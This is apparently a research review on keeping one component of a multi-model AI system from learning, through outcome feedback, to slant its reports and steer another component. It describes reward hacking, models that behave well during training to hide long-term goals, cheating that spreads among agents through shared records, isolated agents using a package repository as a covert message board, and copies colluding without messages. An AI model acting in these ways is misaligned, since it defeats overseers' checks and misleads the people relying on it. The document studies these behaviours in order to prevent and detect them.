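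If one model serves as both the report writer (A) and the decision maker (B), the developers could route everything B learns from outcomes into a removable region of the model and switch that region off whenever the model acts as A. They know which tokens belong to B, so they could label them perfectly. The result would be much like freezing the base model and giving each role its own adapter, a small set of added weights.

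Routing can also affect data that wasn't labeled for it. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed a single token, "California", to one number in its hidden states. Afterwards that number was also associated with Oregon, Colorado and Sacramento, which they hadn't routed there, an effect they call absorption. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a later variant of the method, in which unlabeled examples of the unwanted material mostly updated the region set aside for it.

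*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) applied the idea to reward hacking, where a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend. Its method, GRAFT, adds two adapters to a frozen model and uses both when the model generates answers. A monitor flags some of the answers in which the model cheats. Unflagged answers update both adapters, while flagged answers update only the "forget" adapter, at double strength. The developers delete that adapter after training. The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gains no reward by fooling it.

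Ward and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model that had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returned both a solution and a test, and earned the reward if its solution passed its own test. The monitor detected only one kind of cheating, replacing the test with a trivial one. When they penalized flagged answers, the model instead learned to delete the rule against reusing numbers, which it did about 26% of the time. With GRAFT, the model used trivial tests in up to 38% of its answers during training. After they deleted the forget adapter, it almost never cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When they updated both adapters on every answer and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

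This is a strong result, but it doesn't show that routing would catch slanted reports that no monitor flags. Undetectable cheating never emerged in this experiment, probably because the model was already earning its reward through detectable cheating. Some of the smaller experiments are more informative here, since undetectable cheating kept occurring during training and deleting the adapter still reduced it. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak.

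They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding work. Half of the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When prompted to cheat, the GRAFT model did so on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Without that prompt, most of the models rarely cheated and the comparison was inconclusive. Each method had only one training run.

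Useful skills can end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is turned off. To limit this, GRAFT trains the model part of the time with the forget adapter off, as it will be when the model is used. Without that step, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of six small test environments. The method also needs a monitor that detects at least some of the unwanted behavior. In the loan experiment, the monitor flagged almost nothing in summaries that conveyed nationality through their tone.

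### Local rewards that predict the system outcome

A local reward, computed only from A's input and output, can still contain everything the developers wanted to keep from A. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) deliberately builds such rewards to improve multi-component systems without running the whole system for every small change.

They start by running the system up to a component and sampling two possible outputs. They continue the run from each output, several times if necessary, and label the output that leads to the higher average system reward as the better one. A language model then learns a score $r$ from many such pairs by minimizing

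$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $x$ is the component's input, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the better and worse outputs, and $\sigma$ converts the difference between their scores into a probability. Once training has fitted the score, it can rate new outputs without running anything downstream.

For A, this is a learned version of frozen-downstream scoring. The slanted report again leads to a higher total than the plain one, so every comparison between them would train the score to rank the slanted one higher. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues designed their method so that the output with the highest local score also has the highest expected system reward, and they prove that this holds under certain conditions. Isolation is meant to prevent this link between a component's score and the system's reward.

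Optimas improved all five systems it was tested on. Scores rose from 33.8 to 50.5 on questions that require several searches, and from 36.7 to 38.9 on coding. On average, Optimas did 11.9% better than the strongest competing method. Its learned scores agreed with the system reward on 78% of pairs of outputs, while a language model that was given 20 examples and judged the outputs agreed on about 50%, no better than guessing.

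One of the learned scores was higher for short answers. The system metric was F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of a reference answer, so extra words reduced F1. Optimas then found a prompt telling the component to keep its answers short. A bias specific to the final metric had thus reached a component's instructions through a local score. This bias is harmless here, but a bias toward reports without caveats could reach a component's instructions the same way.

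Optimas also refits the scores to new runs as the system changes. Developers could do something similar by accident if they regularly updated A's overseer with examples of reports that had turned out well. To keep the objective local, they need to check where the overseer's training labels came from as well as what it takes as input. If producing the labels required running B or observing its results, the objective contains cross-component credit.

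#### Predicted gradients

An older technique passes credit across an interface in the form of a predicted gradient. In *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2016) wanted to update each part of a network without waiting for the rest to run. When A sends its output $a$ to B, a small extra model $M$ immediately predicts the gradient that will eventually come back. A uses the prediction in its update:

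$$\theta_A \leftarrow \theta_A - \alpha\,M(a)\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial\theta_A}$$

Later, when the true gradient is available, training adjusts $M$ to match it.

In the earlier numerical example, A's own gradient was 0.4, and B's loss added −6.4 in joint training. If $M$ has learned to predict −6.4, A's total gradient is again −6. A would then learn as it does in joint training, even though the code would contain a stop-gradient at the interface.

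Jaderberg and colleagues demonstrated this with two networks. Network A received a stream of handwritten digits and was trained to count the odd ones, while network B, which ran less often, was trained to count the threes using only A's messages. When no gradients passed from B to A, nothing trained A to include information about threes in its messages, and B performed poorly. When A received predictions of those gradients instead, B became about as accurate as in end-to-end training.

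The method also carried credit back in time past the point where gradients stopped. On a task that involved repeating a sequence, a network that passed gradients back through only three steps could handle a total length of 5. Predicted gradients raised this to 33, and adding another training task raised it to 59. *Understanding Synthetic Gradients and Decoupled Neural Interfaces* (Czarnecki, Świrszcz and colleagues, 2017) later proved that training with predicted gradients converges for linear networks, including ones with many layers.

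### Selection among myopic learners

Credit can also return when nothing in A's training signal refers to the outcome. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with myopic learners, which optimized only for immediate performance. They call an incentive *present* if some behavior would improve performance, and *revealed* if enough training would teach the learner that behavior. A myopic training signal can hide an incentive without removing it. They asked whether the hidden incentive would reappear if another process selected among myopic learners.

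The selection process was population-based training, which developers use to tune training settings automatically. It trains many learners in parallel and compares their performance at regular intervals. It then replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, and makes small random changes to every learner's settings.

#### Two small tests

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. The second number has a variance of 1, so predicting 0.5 instead of 0 raises the expected squared error from 1 to 1.25. Total error over the two steps still falls if the first number's variance is normally above 0.25. A myopic learner should never make this trade, because the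 benefit comes after the step it is training on.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. The table shows its reward.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents with REINFORCE and gave future rewards a weight of zero, so the agents should have learned to defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because it shows that the agent is sacrificing present reward for a later gain.

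Without selection, the learners passed both tests. With population-based training they often failed, especially when populations were large and the intervals between selections were short. Each learner's training signal was still as short-sighted, but large populations were more likely to contain a learner that happened to make the sacrifice, and selection then copied that learner.

Population-based training produced cooperation even when selection was based on one-step intervals, so measuring performance over a longer period can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues tested that explanation by replacing population-based training with an outer layer of REINFORCE that maximized the sum of rewards over each interval. As expected, cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

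They traced this to a correlation between present and past behavior. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so it is now collecting the benefit. Selection based on a single round can favor it even though defecting in that round would have earned more. To check, they trained agents without selection, using Q-learning, which estimates the average reward after each action. They again gave future rewards no weight. The agents mostly repeated their previous move, so the averages mainly compared repeated cooperation, worth 0, with repeated defection, worth −0.5. In 10 of 30 runs, the agents cooperated most of the time. This happened only from a particular starting point the researchers had chosen, but it shows that setting the weight on future rewards to zero doesn't guarantee myopic behavior.

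#### Recommenders and context swapping

The larger experiment used the news recommender later reused in work on the path-specific method. Each of 20 small networks learned by ordinary supervised training to predict which article a user would click, and the selection process compared their accuracy every ten steps. In this setup, a network can raise its score by making users more predictable.

Over 20 trials, selection made the networks more accurate and faster to learn. It also made the user base and users' interests change faster, and made those interests change more overall. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. Better recommenders might change their users more simply because they are better, so Krueger and colleagues also compared networks with the same accuracy. Selection was associated with larger changes in users above 60% accuracy and smaller changes below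 it, which suggests that only fairly capable networks could exploit the incentive.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. When a learner makes a sacrifice, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favors the sacrifice. In both small tests, context swapping reduced the behavior to nearly the level seen without selection. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection at every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

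In the recommender experiment, context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the changes in users. The copies of the service had developed different audiences, so a network that had learned to serve one audience was badly prepared for the next. Swapping mainly made learning harder for networks trained without selection.

Swapping would move each version of A, the report writer, between different copies of B. This could stop A from gaining by training its own B to respond to a private code. It wouldn't prevent ordinary steering, because A's score would include B's decision before the next swap.

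#### Choosing checkpoints and settings

Developers who never use population-based training still select among versions of A. They save many checkpoints, try several learning rates and data mixtures, and keep the version that works best. If they judge versions by the system's outcome, those that happen to steer B have an advantage.

A simple calculation shows how large it might be. Suppose that training leaves the versions with varying amounts of slant, and that slant has a correlation $\rho$ with the system score. If both are normally distributed, the version with the highest score among $N$ will on average have

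$$\rho\, e_N$$

standard deviations more slant than a typical version, where $e_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. That maximum is about 1.5 for ten versions and 2.5 for a hundred. With a correlation of 0.3, choosing the best of a hundred adds about 0.75 standard deviations. A single choice can't add more slant than one of the versions already had. But if the developers train the next hundred versions from the winner, and then choose again, the slant can accumulate.

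The Krueger study used tiny networks with built-in incentives, so it shows that selection can undo myopic training but not how strongly selection would affect large models. To prevent this effect, developers should choose A's checkpoints and settings by its local score, and finish choosing before they test the assembled system. They can still use the system test to decide whether to release the system. But if they keep trying new versions of A until the system passes, they are also selecting A by the system's results.

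### Records and other models' outputs

Developers often retrain a component on records from its own use. Suppose they train A to imitate only its reports from cases that turned out well. The first update has the same expected direction as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for good outcomes and 0 for bad ones, even though the procedure looks like ordinary supervised learning.

If A initially writes slanted and plain reports equally often, and 90% of cases with slanted reports turn out well compared with 50% of those with plain reports, then 64% of the reports in the filtered records are slanted. If A learns to match that proportion and the developers repeat the process, each round multiplies the odds of a slanted report by 1.8, so A writes slanted reports 85% of the time after three rounds and 95% after five. Filtering by A's accuracy alone would avoid this, as long as B's decisions can't change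 what counts as accurate.

Unfiltered records can also mislead, because the results in them already reflect what happened downstream. Krueger and colleagues recall a medical case in which asthma patients appeared to have a lower risk from pneumonia because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A risk model trained on those records could lead doctors to give these patients less care. Similarly, a report writer trained on past results may describe a type of project as safe because B has always had those projects carefully audited.

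#### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Removing suspicious examples may not be enough if another model wrote the data. In 2025, researchers reported that a language model can pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to that trait, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then becomes more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favorite animal.

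This matters for isolation because B may have written some of A's training data, such as practice case files. Training on that text could give A a tendency that B learned from outcomes, even though A would get no reward for influencing B.

Researchers dispute how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small adapter, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the prompt. One student that learned to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training.

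In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo did find transfer when they trained all the weights, using a much smaller model and a different optimizer. They also tested whether teacher and student need to be the same model. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparable student trained on neutral numbers did, and the typical increase in those cases.

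| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these shares were well above chance, so transfer between different models is much weaker but not absent. Much of the signal was simply how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only those frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

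Testing A for B's specific trait may also miss a transfer. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students sometimes shifted more toward a color similar to their teacher's favorite than toward the favorite itself.

These experiments used simple preferences, mostly for animals and colors. No one has yet shown that a habit such as dropping caveats would spread this way. A cautious developer could still train A on text from people, or from a model that has never learned from the system's outcomes. If that isn't practical, a data-writing model from a different family than A would probably pass on much less.

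### Prompts and surrounding software

Developers can still change a frozen component's behavior through its harness, which consists of its prompt, its tools, its memory and the software that runs it. Other AI agents can now improve the harness automatically.

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 that had a single tool for running commands. In each round the agent attempted 89 programming tasks. A second agent studied the records to find out why attempts succeeded or failed, and a third edited the harness. Every edit came with a prediction of which tasks it would fix or break, and the next round's results determined whether to keep it. Over ten rounds, which took about 32 hours, the success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0% without any change to the model's weights.

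This optimizes text and code files, instead of weights, for the system outcome. It can also affect more of the system than weight training, because one edit can change several components at once. The finished harness raised success by 5 to 10 points on three other models, so most of its improvements weren't specific to GPT-5.4. On a separate set of 500 software problems, the gain was 0.4 points, which is too small to mean much.

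Tools, memory and the software between the model and its tools produced the gain, and each helped when added on its own. The new system prompt alone made performance worse. A developer who inspected only A's prompt would therefore miss the parts that mattered most in this experiment. Memory deserves particular attention in a system like the report writer's, because a note such as "cases with long risk sections tend to stall" would give A information about B that was withheld from A during training.

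Lin and colleagues didn't let the editing agent modify the program that checked the answers, switch to another model or increase the amount of reasoning. These limits prevent some ways of cheating on the score, but not edits that help one component steer another. The agent was also much better at predicting which tasks an edit would fix than which it would break, so its predictions wouldn't be a reliable warning of side effects.

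To keep A isolated, developers can let outcomes guide changes to B's part of the harness and use only A's local score for changes to A's part. Anything the two share, such as a common memory, needs the same rule as A's part. Developers can read each harness edit and undo it, an advantage they lack with weights. Some edits will still be hard to judge. For example, an instruction to put the recommendation first and keep the risks brief might make reports clearer but also make B less likely to ask for an audit.

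## What isolated components can still do when deployed together

Suppose the developers trained the report writer, A, on a purely local objective, shared no weights between it and the decision maker, B, and did not select it for the system's results, so that outcomes had no way to shape it. A may still have goals that its training never tested. In use, it also reads text from other components, some of which may be copies of the same base model, and it runs inside a program written for some purpose. The concern about untested goals rests on argument, while experiments, most of them from 2026, are relevant to the other concerns.

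### Goals that a local score can't detect

A local objective scores only A's reports, so two versions of A could write identical reports in training for different reasons. One tries to be accurate, while the other wants certain projects to succeed and writes accurately because it expects developers to retrain it otherwise. Both get the same score, so the objective doesn't favor the first. This is one reason myopic training doesn't guarantee a myopic component.

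In the comments on Demski's *Partial Agency*, Hubinger argued that a far-sighted model can look short-sighted and so survive selection, either because its goal gives less weight to later events or because it is deceptive. He also thought that far-sighted algorithms might often be simpler than ones that ignore some of their effects, which could make them easier for training to find. Demski replied that if manipulation puts a model at a disadvantage, manipulators lose in the long run, though they might be common before then because they are simple. His reply covers components that manipulate during training, but not those that avoid the disadvantage by waiting until training is over.

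In Wei Dai's example of tampering, a model's goal is a low value in the memory location where the computer stores its loss. For a long time, it could get one only by answering well, so it would do well on a wide range of questions. Once it understood the computer well enough, it could output text that exploits a software flaw and overwrites the value. One reply was that trained models should acquire simpler goals tied to their inputs, much as animals avoid pain instead of trying to spread their DNA. The counterargument was that with varied enough data, a model with a simple goal would eventually score worse than one whose goal was to lower the stored loss. Gradient isolation does not protect against this tampering, because the tampering would improve A's own local score.

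In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more general reason to expect far-sighted goals, which is that goals don't have a time limit by default. A model trained on five-minute math problems may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, and that goal doesn't end after five minutes. Similarly, a report writer could learn the goal of making projects go well, which includes outcomes beyond the interface.

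Carlsmith also gives the main objection, which is that training doesn't push a model toward such goals and penalizes them whenever they reduce reward. The math model would score badly if it spent its five minutes on an open letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century. Developers can also look for such goals, for example by giving A practice cases in which a slanted report would save a promising project and scoring only the report's accuracy. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with a long-term goal might report accurately to keep training from changing the goal.

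Training could also create a long-term goal directly, if having one led the model to behave well in training for the sake of its later plans. Lindner's point about manipulating an overseer applies here too, because each small step of training would have to improve the score. Carlsmith doubts that slightly lengthening a model's time horizon would improve it. He points out that no tiny change to a person's synapses would make someone who mainly wants time with family devoted to the distant future. He doesn't rule out that training could create such a goal, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable.

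Isolation also tends to start after A has already been trained in other ways. A usually begins as a general language model trained on text by people who plan years ahead, and it may also have had reinforcement learning on long tasks. Any goals it picked up from this training are in its weights before the first local update. The local objective doesn't reward those goals, but it weakens them only where they lower the score on reports. Developers could avoid the problem by training A from scratch, but A would then lack most of its ability. None of this shows how often a component with a good local score would have such goals.

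### Cheating through a shared record

Components can influence one another during use even if nobody updates their weights. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program failed, because the test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or tailor code to them, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that input.

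When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

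The table shows how often agents cheated when Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 attempts. But Vaid cites another study from 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so which models cheat more may depend on the setting.

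An agent that sees a cheat in the record learns a method that works and whether the system tolerates cheating. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so tolerance matters. The method seems to matter too, because when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

The experiments never rewarded an agent for what its teammates did, but the cheater's work alone was enough to influence the other agents. A chat message in which the cheater recommended its approach made no difference. Old reports can therefore influence A even if developers keep notes about outcomes out of its memory. Developers could limit this by showing A only reports that passed its own local check.

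The effect was much weaker without the original context. In a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Clearing a component's context between cases should therefore remove most of this influence, but also anything useful the component had learned.

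Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. No agents cheated on the next problem.

Warnings from honest agents kept the share in these networks at 12%. In smaller teams, the effect of a warning depended on when it came. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted.

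Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Cheating has also spread in a working research system. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. Although DeepMind had told the agents not to cheat, 14% of them did, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

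Components may also find channels that nobody meant them to have. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation used an internal package repository as a message board. They organized a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. How much agents in such incidents influence one another is harder to say. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents would be unlikely to find a message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

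### Partners that learn within a conversation

The agents in Vaid's experiments copied what they saw. An agent could also deliberately change how a partner behaves. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to do this. The networks played a prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds against varied partners, without knowing which partner they had. They learned to work out the partner's strategy from its moves and adapt to it during the game, without any change to their weights.

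Weis and colleagues then froze one of these networks and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one by making cooperation the frozen network's best response while taking the larger share of the reward. So a component with frozen weights can still change its behavior if it can learn from context. When two extorting networks met, each pushed the other toward cooperation within a single game.

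Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained small language models to steer their partners in similar games. The partner updated its weights after every 20 rounds, and the steering model learned from a reward that covered several of those updates. In competitive games, the steering model led its partner into outcomes that the steering model could exploit. In cooperative games, it led its partner into better joint outcomes.

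In both studies, the steering agent learned from rewards that depended on its partner's moves, and isolation removes such rewards. The studies show that a component that adapts in context can be steered, but not that an isolated component would start steering it. An isolated A might still have learned some persuasion skills in pretraining, and it would have more opportunity to use them in a long exchange with B than in a single report.

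### Copies that think alike

Developers often build several components from one base model. Two of these components might coordinate without exchanging messages, because each can predict that the other will reason as it does.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument for cooperating with a copy of oneself, using a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting gives a player a better result whatever the other player does. But if the other player is certain to make the same choice, either both will cooperate or both will defect, and each does better if both cooperate. Evidential decision theory accepts this reasoning because a player's choice is evidence about what its copy will choose. Causal decision theory rejects it because the choice doesn't cause the copy to do anything. Such cooperation doesn't require a long-term goal, so a myopic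 component could take part in it.

Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of them reached full cooperation at around 60% to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but not at all at 100%. Each setting had only ten samples. In the models' written reasoning, the usual motive was the player's own payoff.

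When the prompt didn't mention similarity, nearly all of the models defected, so copies don't necessarily cooperate on their own initiative. Cooperation was also much harder with more than two players. A well-isolated A has nothing to gain from cooperating, because no other component affects its local score. But if the developers graded several copies of A against one another, the copies could benefit from cooperating, since they could all put in less effort without losing rank.

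Components can also coordinate by simply making the same choice. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a letter or a city. When matching earned a reward, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When differing earned the reward, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Pairs of different models matched less often. Telling a model that its partner was a copy had little effect, so most of the agreement probably comes from similar habits rather than reasoning about the partner.

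Tan and colleagues tested whether copies would use such habits to break a rule. Each copy took a four-question quiz with only two of the answers in its private notes. All the copies could edit a wiki, but the wiki had no search function or list of pages, so a copy could find another's answer only by guessing the exact title of its page. The prompt forbade sharing answers and didn't mention that the other players were copies. Averaged over five models, copies got 17% of their missing answers from another copy's page in groups of two, and 56% in groups of 128.

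If $p_t$ is the share of one model's copies that choose title $t$, and $q_t$ is the share for another model, a copy of each will choose the same title with probability

$$\sum_t p_t\, q_t$$

For two copies of one model, both shares are the same. The probability was 0.64 for two copies of Gemma 3 27B and 0.30 for two copies of Qwen3-8B, but only 0.05 for one of each. Groups that mixed the two models therefore shared fewer answers than the unmixed groups did on average.

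More capable models didn't collude more, although the rate ranged from 13% to 93% across models in groups of 128. With 16 copies, Claude Opus 4.6 never shared answers under the rule but obtained 55% of them without it, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 rarely shared answers with or without the rule.

There is also good evidence that copies fail to agree when no choice stands out. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) used a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The first player can signal with a light, but the two have never agreed on what the light means. A correct guess from the light earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can instead reveal the animal, which guarantees a total reward of 5. GPT-5.2 revealed the animal about 75% of the time. When told that its partner was an identical copy, it did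 so only about 5% of the time, and otherwise turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light gave its partner no information. Gemini 3 Pro did better because it consistently used the light to mean a cat, so it could play successfully with a copy of itself.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about coding agents and notes that Hayler and colleagues used an older generation of models. But newer models do not always do better, since Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the animal far less often than GPT-5.2.

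It therefore looks difficult for A and B to invent a secret code without communicating, but they can easily share an association they both already have. If both come from the same base model, a tone that suggests doubt to A probably suggests doubt to B as well. Building them from different model families would weaken these shared associations but wouldn't remove the ones that all language models learn from human text.

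### Long-term aims in the surrounding program

A system can pursue a long-term aim even if none of its components has one. Suppose a program stores the instruction "raise the number of completed projects this year". Each week it has one component propose next steps and another forecast the result of each. It then carries out the step forecast to complete the most projects and saves what happened. Each component only answers its current question, but the program pursues the year-long aim in the stored instruction by repeatedly choosing steps this way. If the forecaster correctly predicts that skipping an audit would complete the most projects, the program skips the audit, although no component had an incentive to avoid oversight.

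This kind of selection can also bring back steering. Suppose an isolated A still writes a slanted report 20% of the time by accident. The program asks for five drafts, runs B on each, and keeps the one that leads to the best predicted outcome. If slanted drafts always win this comparison, the system uses one whenever at least one of the five is slanted, which happens with probability

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

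The share of slanted reports thus rises from 20% to 67% without any training. The program could prevent this by choosing among drafts by their local score alone.

In larger systems, a planner may take over much of the program's role. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists five decisions an orchestrator makes: when to create sub-agents, which one to give a task to, how they communicate, how to combine their results, and when to stop. Moonshot trains its Kimi orchestrator on the final result and says K2.6 can coordinate 4,000 steps. Short-sighted sub-agents in such a system can each do a harmless piece of a plan whose purpose they never learn. The survey found no method that used reinforcement learning to train the decision to stop, which matters for a system that is supposed to halt when people ask.

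People can read and change the long-term aim when it is kept outside the components, in an instruction or a line of code. They lose much of this advantage when the planner is itself a model trained on outcomes, because its weights may then contain aims that aren't in its instructions.

### Swap tests

Developers can check whether A and B have come to depend on each other by replacing one of them with a component from a separate training run. If the pair relied on a private convention, the replacement won't know it, and performance should fall. Researchers call performance with the original partner self-play and performance with the replacement cross-play. With $S$ separately trained pairs, and $J(A_i, B_j)$ for the score when the report writer from run $i$ works with the decision maker from run $j$, the gap is

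$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} J(A_i,B_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} J(A_i,B_j)$$

Agents that play almost perfectly with their training partners can do much worse with new ones. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and cooperate by giving a limited number of hints. In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), three-player teams trained with Other-Play, a method meant to discourage arbitrary conventions, scored 23.98 out of 25 when the agents had trained together but 17.36 when they came from different training runs. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), which introduced the method, acknowledges that agents could still form secret conventions, such as using any color hint to request a particular move.

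Researchers usually get replacement partners by rerunning the same code with different random numbers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked whether this makes the test too easy in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* They trained agents with 11 variants of the code and found that partners from different variants scored 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for partners from the same variant. Rerunning the same code therefore seems adequate for getting replacement partners, although they tried only one game and one training method.

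A fall in performance doesn't prove that A was steering B. When the developers train B on reports from a frozen A, B learns A's vocabulary and typical mistakes, and would do worse with another report writer for that reason alone. Testing B on the same facts in different words, as C3's replays allow, can help show whether the fall comes from B's familiarity with A's reports or from steering.

If performance doesn't fall, the result is even harder to interpret. As with the search system s3, the replacement may respond to the same tricks. Two components from separate runs may also share conventions inherited from the same base model, as the copies of Gemma did when they chose the same page titles. Language models may share some conventions even across developers. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini in the same Hanabi teams. Grok 3 Mini had averaged 14.9 when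 it played with copies of itself, and o4-mini had averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between the two. This also means that a weaker replacement will probably lower performance somewhat because it is less capable.

A swap test on the day of release won't detect adaptation that A and B develop later through shared memory, so developers need to repeat it after the system has been in use, once with the memory intact and once with it cleared. The test may also miss a component that is waiting for a better opportunity to pursue a long-term goal, because it can behave the same with every partner. If A's wording leads B to skip audits and the score doesn't count audits, a swap could restore the audits without changing the score. Developers should therefore compare how often B asks for an audit, postpones a decision or overrules a report, as well as how well the system performs.
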